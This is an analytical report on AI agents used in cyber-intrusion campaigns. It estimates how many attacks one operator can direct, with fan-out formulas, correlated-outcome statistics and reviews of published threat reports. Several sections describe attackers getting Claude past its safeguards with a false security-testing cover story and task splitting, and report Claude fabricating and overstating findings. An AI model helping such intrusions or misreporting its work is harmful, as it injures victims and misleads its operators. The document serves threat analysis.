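Some outlets applied the 23-hour figure to every attempt. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the agents worked on a website for 23 hours on average "before either breaking in or moving on". *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, puts the average attack at less than 23 hours. The estimate of 55 sites in progress depends on an assumption about how long failed attempts lasted, but a reader who trusted either article would take it as established.

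Reuters' narrower wording has better support. Fagerland gave Reuters his report before publication, and two other accounts of his findings agree with Reuters. The Russian summary gives an average of just under 23 hours for successful attacks, and *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, also attributes an average for successful tasks to NorForge. Both call the figure an average, as the law requires, whereas Reuters' "typically" could also describe a median. The difference might matter here, since at least one task ran for more than five days. Unlike the 23 hours, the estimate of about US$50 per breached site includes the failures, because it is the whole computing bill divided by the number of successes.

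The number of attempts is a little uncertain too. Lowyat.NET attributes 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that NorForge tracked to the Chinese-speaking operator, while Reuters attributes more than 1,200 sites to the same operator. Some projects may have covered more than one site, or the counts may come from different days. Using 1,139 attempts lowers the estimate only from 55 to 52, so this uncertainty matters far less than not knowing how long the failed attempts lasted.

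An average over three weeks can also hide large swings in the number of sites in progress. If the operator had started all 1,200 sites in the first week, and each again took 23 hours, about 160 would have been in progress on average during that week and hardly any afterwards. According to the Russian summary, the operator spread the work over 14 Cairn control panels. This is consistent with an average of a few sites per panel, but it doesn't show how many were in progress at the peak.

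The PaperCut agents gained footholds at a sustained rate of 14 installations an hour, about 70 times the Cairn agents' 0.2 websites an hour. The PaperCut agents repeated one attack on targets already known to run the same software, while the Cairn agents had to look for a different weakness on each site, so the ratio does not measure their relative capability. At their own success rate and 23 hours per attempt, the Cairn agents would have needed nearly 4,000 sites in progress at once to reach 14 an hour.

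### Many targets within two weeks

The same arithmetic can test a claim about simultaneous attacks. Unit 42 studied a different group of Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn in August and September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations and got access or data at 10. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team did this, with simultaneous attempts against 19 organizations within two weeks.

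The average number of operations running at once was well below 19. Individual operations lasted between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours. Even if all 25 fell within the two weeks and each took 50 hours, they would total 1,250 target-hours in a 336-hour window, an average of fewer than four at once. At a more ordinary ten hours each, the average would be below one.

The peak could still have been much higher, even 19, if the operator started most of the operations on the same day. But 19 organizations in two weeks is a throughput of attempts, and an operator who attacked one or two at a time could also have reached it.

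### What a log must record

These estimates would all be unnecessary if a log recorded when work on each target started and ended, how long the target sat idle between those times, and the outcome. Here is such a log for a made-up campaign of four targets over ten hours.

| Target | Start (hour) | End (hour) | Idle hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | foothold |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | foothold |
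| C | 2 | 8 | 1 | agent ran out of options |
| D | 5 | 10 | 0 | operator stopped it |

The throughput is two footholds in ten hours, or 0.2 an hour. The four targets were in progress for a combined 25 hours, an average of 2.5 at a time, with a peak of three based on their start and end times. Without the seven idle hours, the combined time is 18 hours and the average concurrency is 1.8.

A report on this campaign in the style of the Cairn coverage would give four attempts, two successes and an average of seven hours per success. A reader could calculate 1.4 targets in progress by counting only the successes, or 2.8 by assuming every attempt took seven hours. Both figures are wrong, and the reader could not correct them from the report.

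The log should distinguish stopped and unfinished attempts from ordinary failures. The attack on target D might have succeeded an hour later, so its five hours are only a lower limit on how long it would have taken. If a log records such attempts as ordinary failures, the targets will look harder than they are, and an operator who stops attempts early will seem to have weaker agents than one who lets them run.

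For a campaign with several stages, the log must include the time at which each target reaches each stage. With those times, an evaluator could calculate throughput separately for GreyNoise's 12 organizations and separate their days of waiting from their minutes of work. Much of this information probably exists already. Cairn's panels list every project, including failed ones, and a test organizer can have the software record the times automatically.

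Idle time is the hardest entry to get right, because a log of commands shows that the agent paused but not why. During Target B's six idle hours, the agent may have been waiting for a slow server, for the model's provider to lift a limit on the account, or for the operator to answer a question sent at midnight. More computing capacity might shorten the first two kinds of wait, but only more of the operator's attention would shorten the third, so the log should record the reason for each pause as well as its length.

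## How many intrusions one operator can direct

The operator's attention limits how many agents can usefully run at once, because an agent that stops to ask a question does nothing until the operator answers. Robotics researchers studied the same limit in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described a robot by two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot works acceptably well while its operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work alone again. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can keep going, is the number of interactions that fit into one full round of NT + IT:

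FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an AI agent works for three hours and then needs six minutes of its operator's time. Its fan-out, the number of such agents one operator can direct, is 180/6 + 1 = 31. While the operator deals with one agent, the other 30 work, and the next one needs attention just as the operator becomes free. Each agent takes 6 of every 186 minutes, or about 3 percent of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share.

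A high fan-out doesn't imply high throughput. The operator in this example can complete ten reviews an hour, whether the agents work for three hours between reviews or for thirty. If an intrusion needs five reviews, the operator can finish at most two intrusions an hour. Longer neglect times raise that limit only if the agents get further on their own, so that each intrusion needs fewer reviews.

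Olsen and Goodrich noticed that a designer could increase a robot's neglect time just by making it drive more slowly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later measured the effect with simulated robots. With one type of robot, people kept an average of 4.4 active at the slowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed. An AI agent that takes four hours to do an hour's work would likewise have a higher fan-out than a faster one.

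### Why people manage fewer than the formula allows

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance. They put a robot at a random place in a simulated world, gave it a goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently too long. Real operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. The researchers then timed robots in actual use, from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

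In their maze experiments, each person had 18 robots available. People kept about 1.5 of the simplest robots active on average, and about 5 of the robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. When the researchers removed some of the obstacles, people kept about 9 of the planning robots active. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the machine, and fan-out measured on weakly defended targets would be too high for well-defended ones.

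Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, recalling or discovering its situation, and deciding what it should do, as well as giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich thought that getting back into the context of each robot's work was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. An operator with 31 intrusions in progress has to keep track of 31 networks and half-finished plans without confusing them. If getting back into context takes four minutes each time, interaction time rises from six minutes to ten and fan-out falls from 31 to 19. An operator who passes work between agents by hand, like the one Acronis described, spends this extra time at every handover.

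Robots also wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

WT is the time a robot queues while the operator is busy with another, plus the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones, with one of four levels of computer assistance. Including WT lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions. Cuts of that size would reduce a fan-out of 31 to between about 10 and 20.

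Most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed, rather than from queues. Even at the highest level of automation, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 percent. Only three people tested each level, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The same problem probably applies to AI agents, because an operator can easily notice an agent that stops for approval but gets no request for help from one that is following up a mistake.

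Queues form even if the operator notices everything, because agents don't finish at regular intervals. Suppose the operator runs all 31 agents from the example, and the three-hour runs and six-minute reviews vary randomly around those averages, following exponential distributions. Queueing theory gives an average of about 27 agents at work, one under review and three or four waiting. Each request waits about 24 minutes on average. With 21 agents, only about one is waiting on average, and the operator is busy 65 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, so 21 agents may be more realistic than 31.

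With the 24-minute wait, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of only 7, although about 27 agents are working. The formula counts a robot's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. That makes sense for a drone that might fly into danger while it waits, but an AI agent can usually sit idle with little harm. An attacker can therefore run more agents than the fan-out and let some of them queue. The agents lose some time, but the operator, whose time is scarcer, stays fully occupied.

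*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested these formulas in an experiment. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that collected objects from a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, while the number of robots lost rose between four and six, so the researchers put the true fan-out at four to six. None of the four prediction methods they tried gave that answer consistently.

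The basic formula failed because neglect time changed with team size. People with two robots attended to them more than necessary, which shortened the neglect periods, while people with eight left them alone for longer. Estimates from the small teams were therefore too low. An evaluator who watches one operator with two AI agents could make the same error when predicting how many agents that person could direct. The operators also became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, and the basic formula has no term for that.

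### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002. The criminal chose victims opportunistically, partly from scans that Claude ran across thousands of remote-access systems. Claude then helped during live intrusions, sorted the stolen files, analyzed victims' finances to set ransom amounts, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

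Anthropic described the scheme as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations" in a single month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) dropped the word "potentially" and reported that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organizations. Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 reached each stage of the funnel. Its account mentions data taken from a defense contractor, a financial institution and more than one health care provider, so at least four organizations lost data.

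A person directed this campaign throughout. In its November report on a later campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in the extortion case. But the August report says Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. These accounts are compatible if the operator started each piece of work and followed its progress but often let Claude choose the method. For fan-out, the time an operator spends on each agent matters more than who makes the decisions, and time spent watching an agent counts even if the agent makes every choice.

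Anthropic does not report how long the operator worked, but the number of targets allows a rough upper limit on the time spent on each. Someone who worked eight hours a day for 30 days would have 240 hours, or about 14 hours for each of the 17 organizations. The real figure could be far lower, because the operator may not have worked full-time.

The count also doesn't show that the operator attacked several organizations at once. Seventeen in a month is about one every 42 hours, and a person could reach that total by attacking them one at a time. Anthropic's simulated example of a Claude session summary includes an instruction to move to the next victim once the current one is complete, which would fit this pattern. Anthropic does describe Claude extracting data from several victims simultaneously, so the attacks probably overlapped somewhat, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

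### GTG-1002 and its approval points

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the September 2025 campaign against about thirty organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) lists technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

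Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat put the number at four, which would be 13 percent of the thirty targets. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened with the claim that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30. This appears to confuse the targets with the victims.

The human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for groups of Claude instances. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. Because each task looked harmless on its own, Claude carried out work it would probably have refused if it had seen the whole plan. The software tracked each attack and worked on several targets at once, with a separate context for each.

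People stepped in at set points to approve the move from looking at a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", where "campaign" seems to mean the attack on one target. Claude also kept written records of each attack, so one operator could take over from another and an attack could resume after a break without anyone reconstructing what had happened. This should have reduced the effort operators needed to pick an attack back up.

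Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this partly on speed, since Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The blog post originally said "thousands of requests per second", and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Even at the corrected rate, a person couldn't have typed each request, but an ordinary script could have sent them, so speed alone isn't enough to determine how many of the decisions Claude made. Anthropic's descriptions of the individual steps are better evidence, though only Anthropic has examined the records behind them.

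### Calculating fan-out from Anthropic's examples

The report gives times for two illustrative sequences. In one, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and exploring the network behind it, while a person spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours taking and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to keep.

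If Claude's hours are the neglect time and the person's minutes are the interaction time, the fan-out for the first sequence lies between

60/10 + 1 = 7 and 240/2 + 1 = 121.

For the second it lies between

120/20 + 1 = 7 and 360/5 + 1 = 73.

Both ranges are wide because each end pairs a long time with a short one. A fan-out of 121 requires Claude's longest run to have the shortest review. Long runs may be more likely to need long reviews, because they produce more to read, and the range would then be much narrower.

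| Sequence | Short run, long review | Short run, short review | Long run, long review | Long run, short review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 7 | 31 | 25 | 121 |
| Taking data from a database | 7 | 25 | 19 | 73 |

Anthropic doesn't report which runs went with which reviews, so the two middle columns are no better established than the outer ones. But if a single number is needed, one near 25 is a better choice than 121.

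The report also supports a much lower estimate. Anthropic puts the human share at "10 to 20 percent of total effort". If effort means time, each attack takes a tenth to a fifth of an operator's time, so one operator can direct only 5 to 10 attacks at once.

The gap may arise because "effort" counts tasks rather than minutes. Suppose an attack consists of nine tasks of 20 minutes each for Claude and one task of five minutes for a person. The person does 10 percent of the tasks but only 2.7 percent of the work by time, and the fan-out is 37. Anthropic's wording does not make clear which is meant. It describes the 80 to 90 percent as a share of "tactical operations" in one place and of the whole campaign in another. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also pointed out this difference.

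The two sequences also leave out preparation. Someone had to choose the targets, build the software and persuade Claude to cooperate. Suppose each of 30 attacks takes three hours of Claude's time and six minutes of review, for a total of 90 hours for Claude and three for the operator. If the operator also spent 12 hours on preparation, the human share is 15 hours out of 105, or 14 percent. That is within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent, although the fan-out during the attacks is still 31. The 12 hours are part of the set-up cost F in the earlier cost formula, and would matter less as the list of targets grew.

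None of these figures measures the number of agents or attacks per operator. Anthropic has not published how many people ran the campaign or how many attacks each person had in progress at once. If five people had split the thirty targets equally, each would have had six, and the campaign would not have tested whether one person could direct 25. Nobody could have directed attacks on 121 different organizations, because the campaign had only about thirty targets.

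The minutes of human work are also less certain than Claude's hours. Anthropic sees only what happens in Claude, so it would have had to infer how long a review took from pauses and messages. It could not have seen an operator read a report, discuss it with a colleague or test a password with another tool.

Fan-out should count the units that require the operator's decisions, which here were attacks on individual organizations. Each attack used a group of Claude instances under a coordinating program, and each approval point came once per attack rather than once per instance. An operator with ten attacks in progress might have had fifty instances running, but the fan-out would be ten.

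The same figures give a rough estimate of h, the operator's hours per target. A target that goes through every stage requires four to six decisions of 2 to 20 minutes each, or between 8 minutes and 2 hours in total. The half hour assumed in the earlier cost calculation is within this range, but the upper end is four times as high.

Failed attacks also take up operators' attention. Suppose each of the 26 unsuccessful attacks needed one review of 2 to 10 minutes before it ended, and each of the four successes VentureBeat reported needed the full set of reviews. The operators would have spent between 21 minutes and about 3 hours per successful intrusion, not counting preparation. Failures account for most of the lower figure.

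### The time spent on false findings

Besides reporting credentials that didn't work, Claude frequently overstated its results in this campaign, occasionally made them up, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concludes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If the 2 to 10 minutes in Anthropic's first sequence cover only reading and approving, the operator also needs time for checking. Ten minutes of checking in every round would lower the bottom of the range from 7 to 60/20 + 1 = 4 and the top from 121 to 240/12 + 1 = 21. For an agent with a three-hour run and a six-minute review, it would lower fan-out from 31 to about 12. The highest estimates fall the most because they depend on a very short review.

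If the operator misses some false findings and 30 percent of the runs build on them, only eight or nine of the 12 remaining agents are doing useful work.

The operator could skip the checks instead. Suppose 30 percent of findings are false. Without checks, each round takes six minutes of the operator's attention and 70 percent of rounds are useful, so the operator spends about 9 minutes per useful round. A ten-minute check on every finding raises that to about 23 minutes. If computing is cheap and failed attempts do no harm, it is better to skip the checks and let false findings show up as failed attempts.

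A false claim that a password works is exposed as soon as the agent tries to log in, but a false claim that a document is secret can survive until someone who knows the subject reads it. A failed login may also alert the victim, which matters more to a spy who wants to stay hidden for months than to a criminal with many other targets. How much false findings hinder a campaign therefore depends on its purpose as well as on the model's error rate.

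### The dispute over GTG-1002

Security researchers immediately questioned Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got flattery and refusals. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted him doubting that the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, and noted that existing AI toolkits for security testing still needed intensive human intervention and expertise.

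Tentler's demand for logs is reasonable, but he misreads the percentage. Anthropic estimated the share of the work that Claude did, not how often Claude obeyed or succeeded. Claude could have done 90 percent of the work and still failed at most of it, and roughly 26 of the 30 targets seem to have had no confirmed breach. Anthropic also reported that Claude invented credentials, which fits Tentler's experience of the models better than his question suggests.

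Bob Rudis, a vice president at GreyNoise, objected that the campaign was not new in any important way. He accepted that AI made the work faster for "a TINY FRACTION of adversaries" and probably lowered labor costs, but argued that it "doesn't expand the threat model in a meaningful way". Anthropic's report supports part of this, since the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. But lower labor costs could greatly increase the number of victims, even with existing techniques, if Carlini and colleagues are right that labor is what limits tailored attacks.

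Another critic, a security consultant quoted by The Stack, complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders no indicators of compromise (the technical traces that let them search their own systems for the same attacker) and no evidence for the attribution. The Stack also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun worked for a competitor, and Anthropic sells AI for defense, so both sides had a commercial interest. The report does include facts that are awkward for Anthropic, such as the simple cover story that got past Claude's safeguards.

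Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that the attribution to China had no independent confirmation at the time, and that a Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed the accusation as "unfounded speculation". MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, now has an entry on the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report, and every technique in it carries the same single citation, so the entry is not a second investigation.

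Anthropic has partly answered the doubts about autonomy. The company and outside experts told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still require skilled people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described the operators as mostly reduced to giving simple oversight commands, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic*. These statements are compatible, because an approval that takes a second to type can depend on years of experience. But if the work needs an expert, fewer people can do it, even if each can direct many agents.

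On the missing evidence, Anthropic reported that it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations. The Debrief suggested that publishing detailed logs and victims' identities could help imitators and complicate police work. This is the outlet's interpretation, not Anthropic's explanation, and those risks would not prevent the company from publishing totals.

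Independent reports from 2026 show that agents can carry out long attacks with little help, which had been in doubt. METR's investigators found no operator behind the attack on Hugging Face, NorForge watched the Cairn agents choose their own actions, and GreyNoise, Rudis's own company, documented the PaperCut break-ins. None of these findings relies on Anthropic's claims, although METR depended on OpenAI for access to its data.

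The later cases give less support to the claim of novelty. The PaperCut agents repeated an attack on flaws that the software's maker had already announced, which fits Rudis's view that AI mainly makes familiar work faster and cheaper. His "tiny fraction" claim looks weaker, since NorForge found about two dozen exposed copies of Cairn alone. The later cases only partly resolve Tentler's puzzle about refusals. The PaperCut operator used a DeepSeek model, so that campaign can't show how easily attackers could get Claude to cooperate in 2025.

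Later campaigns cannot show who the GTG-1002 operators were or confirm the figures specific to that campaign: the 80 to 90 percent, the length of the reviews, the number of operators and the number of successful intrusions. Anthropic could settle most of the questions about fan-out without naming victims by publishing how many people it believes took part, how many organizations each of them was attacking each hour, and how long the agents waited at each approval point.

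## Why results do not grow in proportion to the number of agents

Even an operator with unlimited attention could rarely count on ten times the results from ten times the agents. The simplest forecast assumes proportional growth and multiplies the number of targets, N, by the success rate from a test, p. For an agent that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, the forecast is therefore 3 break-ins at 30 organizations and 30 at 300.

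This forecast gets the average right if the tested targets represent the real ones. If many operators each attacked 30 such organizations, they would average three successes, whether or not the outcomes depended on one another. But if the outcomes do depend on one another, a single operator could easily finish with none or with ten. The success rate may also fall as the campaign grows, because the agents compete for computing capacity, interfere with one another, or set off an alarm that stops them all.

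### Targets that fall together

How far one operator's result may stray from the average depends on the intra-class correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, the outcome at one target reveals nothing about the others, and at ρ = 1 all the targets succeed or fail together. The variance of the number of successes is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Each target contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the other N − 1 targets. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

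With 30 targets and a success rate of 10 percent, the expected number of successes is three for any value of ρ, but the other figures depend strongly on ρ.

| ρ | Expected successes | Standard deviation | Chance of no successes | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.6 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5.1 | 51% | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 9.0 | 90% | 10% |

The two chances in the middle row also depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. They come from the beta-binomial, a standard model in which the success rate varies from one campaign to the next. The value of 0.3 is illustrative and was not measured.

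The bottom row shows the case where every attack depends on the same flaw in common software. Suppose all 30 organizations use the same remote-access product, and the agents' only way in is a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of being usable. The agents would get into either all 30 organizations or none, although the average would still be three.

The PaperCut campaign was close to the favorable end of this range, since the same attack worked on hundreds of installations. The agent that Unit 42 followed was at the other end, since the same login requirement stopped all three of its attempts. Suppose each attempt had an even chance of failing. All three would fail one time in eight if they were independent, but one time in two if a single setting decided them all. These failures are therefore weaker evidence against the agent than three independent failures would be.

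Outcomes can also be linked across unrelated targets when the attackers are copies of one model. The copies have the same gaps in ability, so a step that one cannot complete may also stop the others, even on quite different systems. Lohn's formula for many independent attempts would then overstate the chance of a breach.

Outcomes are even more closely linked when targets share a supplier. Attackers using ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model run hacking tools, compromised customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup. An FBI alert said this gave access to more than 2,250 "downstream tenants" (separate customer environments reachable through those customers), according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Those tenants count as opportunities rather than footholds, and access to all of them came from the same compromise.

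The effective number of targets is the number of independent targets that would carry the same information as the linked ones:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

At ρ = 0.3, 30 targets give about as much information about the success rate as 3 independent ones. Testing 300 organizations of the same kind instead of 30 would take ten times the work and add almost no information, because the effective number of targets can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. Testing more varied organizations helps far more. If the 30 organizations used ten different products, with three organizations using each, and results were correlated only between organizations with the same product, the same ρ would give about 19 effective targets.

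An attacker can exploit the correlation between outcomes at different targets. With a success probability of p = 0.1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.3, a success at one target raises the chance at another from 10 percent to 37 percent (p + ρ(1 − p)), and a failure lowers it to 7 percent. An operator who tries one organization first and then decides whether to continue with similar ones will waste fewer attempts than the simple forecast implies. A test that fixes the list of targets in advance can't measure that gain.

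### Work that agents cannot divide

Some parts of a campaign take the same time however many agents are available. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out the consequence for parallel computers in 1967. If s is the serial share, the part of the work that cannot run in parallel, then A agents finish the job faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / [s + (1 − s)/A].

If 5 percent of a campaign's 1,000 hours of work is serial, a hundred agents can divide only 950 hours among themselves. They finish that part in 9.5 hours, but the serial work still takes 50. The campaign therefore takes 59.5 hours, so a hundred agents are only about 17 times as fast as one. A thousand agents would take about 51 hours. The extra 900 agents save less than nine hours, and no number of agents can make the campaign more than 20 times as fast.

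If the serial part is the operator's own attention, this ceiling of 1/s equals the fan-out.

Waiting time has the same effect within a single intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky studied. The attackers broke in by hand and later installed an agent, which set itself up in two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines and copied a database in less than an hour.

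That is about six hours of activity, but the attackers took three to four days to get from installing the agent to controlling the domain administrators' accounts. Even an AI agent that did that work instantly would have shortened the intrusion by only 6 to 8 percent. Kaspersky noted that restarts of the attackers' server mostly happened during business hours in China's time zone, so some of the delay may be evenings when the attackers were not working.

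Preparation can have the opposite effect, because an operator can do it once and reuse the results. Amdahl's calculation is for a job of fixed size, but John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, and that the serial part often doesn't grow with the size of the job.

Suppose the 50 serial hours in the example are all preparation, and each of 100 targets then takes 9.5 hours of an agent's time. If the operator extends the list to 1,000 targets without preparing anything new, 100 agents finish in 145 hours, about 2.4 times as long as they need for 100 targets. The preparation per target drops from 30 minutes to 3.

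The PaperCut campaign took four hours to gain its first real foothold, which is about half a minute for each of the 440 installations. The Cairn agents needed a different weakness for each site, so they could reuse less of their preparation. An operator can reuse preparation only where targets are alike, and similar targets are also the most likely to fail together. A campaign built on one flaw therefore needs little preparation per target, but its results are very hard to forecast.

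### Vapor Panda and computing capacity

Agents that work separately may still depend on the same supply of computing. A Chinese-linked espionage group, which the security company CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 as Vapor Panda, began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. Over the next 11 days, Help Net Security reports, the group used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defense and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications providers.

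iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX is a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, a planner and a shared record of discoveries. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A main agent handed work to planning agents and worker agents. Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered include instructions in Chinese from an operator who stepped in at decision points.

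The number of successes depends heavily on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity (what attackers do after breaking in) at nine organizations, where the group had installed backdoors, or hidden ways to return. CrowdStrike also saw the group trying passwords across many accounts at 12 or more others. But the company told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, roughly 70 percent of the list, were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes both confirmed compromises and targets where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

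The success rate is anywhere from 4.5 percent (nine of 200) to 70 percent (about 140 of 200), depending on which count a reader accepts. Both counts may be accurate for different stages of the attack, if the group gained footholds in many organizations but went further in only a few. The count of nine may also be too low, because in one case the operator told the agents to find Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software, and CrowdStrike would have had trouble seeing what happened on those. The later article in The Vanguard USA dropped the qualification about confidence and reported that the group had breached about 140 targets.

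The campaign attacked about 18 organizations a day. It produced fewer than one confirmed case of post-exploitation a day, or about 13 compromises a day by the broader count. These rates may change, because CyberScoop reported that the campaign was still active, and attacks in progress on the eleventh day could have succeeded later.

Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's operations against hacking groups, told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is at least 37 times as many commands, but the group didn't necessarily get 37 times as many victims, because some commands were used on routes that failed before the agents moved on to others. Estimating the gain in victims would require a baseline, such as the number of organizations that the same operators broke into by hand over a similar period.

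CrowdStrike cautiously concluded that the breadth of the agents' work "likely enables a single operator" to attack more targets at once than manual work would allow, as quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

The most useful figure for capacity comes from one intrusion, in which the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion input tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and input tokens are those that a model reads rather than writes. As an illustration, suppose the group had pursued all 200 organizations to that depth. Eleven days contain 950,400 seconds, so the planning would have required

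200 × 1.4 billion / 950,400 ≈ 295,000 tokens per second.

Pursuing only the nine confirmed organizations to the same depth would have required about 13,000 tokens per second, and pursuing all 140 would have required about 206,000. An operator limited to 30,000 tokens per second could have pursued about 20 organizations that far within the 11 days. Adding 100 agents would not have raised that number, and each agent would have spent more of its time waiting for the model.

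These rates are probably too high as a forecast. CrowdStrike gave the figure for one intrusion, which may have been unusually large, and an attack that fails early would cost far less. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* describes the figure as an estimate for "a single intrusion attempt", which a reader could easily take to mean the cost of every attempt.

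Repeated context may also inflate the figure. At each step, an agent usually resends its instructions and much of its history to the model, and every repetition counts as input. Suppose a planning agent reads 100,000 tokens at each step, of which 1,000 are new. After 14,000 steps it has read 1.4 billion tokens, but only about 14 million were new. Many model providers store the processed form of repeated text and charge less for it. If 99 percent of the input was repeated, the 200 deep intrusions would have required about 3,000 new tokens per second, plus the smaller amount of computation needed to reuse the rest.

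Limited computing power could therefore have stopped Vapor Panda from going further at more organizations, but the published figures don't show that it did. The group may have had no interest in most of the victims once it was inside, or defenders may have removed it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the group may have cut its costs by running models in its own computing environment. In that case, its hardware would have been the limit rather than the price of each token.

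Stolen accounts loosen the limit further. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's decoy sensors recorded ARTEX agents stealing access keys for AI models, and that the stolen keys were then used to get computing for more thefts. Such an operator's computing capacity grows with the campaign, at least until the owners of the keys notice the charges.

### More agents on the same task

Agents that must cooperate spend part of their effort on coordination. If every agent exchanges messages with every other, A agents have A(A − 1)/2 connections. Ten agents have 45 connections and a hundred have 4,950, so a tenfold increase in agents brings a 110-fold increase in connections. If each agent reports only to a coordinator, a hundred agents need a hundred connections, but the coordinator may then become the serial part of the work.

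*Silo-Bench* (2026) measures this loss by comparing teams with a single agent that receives all the information for a task at once. It defines the cost of coordination as

1 − (the team's success rate) / (the single agent's success rate).

If one agent solves 80 percent of the tasks and a pair solves 60 percent, the relative loss is 25 percent. Even teams of two had measured losses of 15 to 49 percent. In the largest teams, with 50 agents, the loss reached 80 to 100 percent on the two harder levels of tasks, so they solved at most a fifth as many tasks as one agent could. Agents in large teams also communicated more sparsely, when they most needed to combine what they knew.

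The paper attributes the failures to coordination rather than task difficulty, partly because a single agent's success rate differs by only about 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels, while the gap for teams is over 18 points. Those gaps are too similar to be strong evidence. Comparing teams with a single agent on the same tasks is better evidence because the difficulty is identical.

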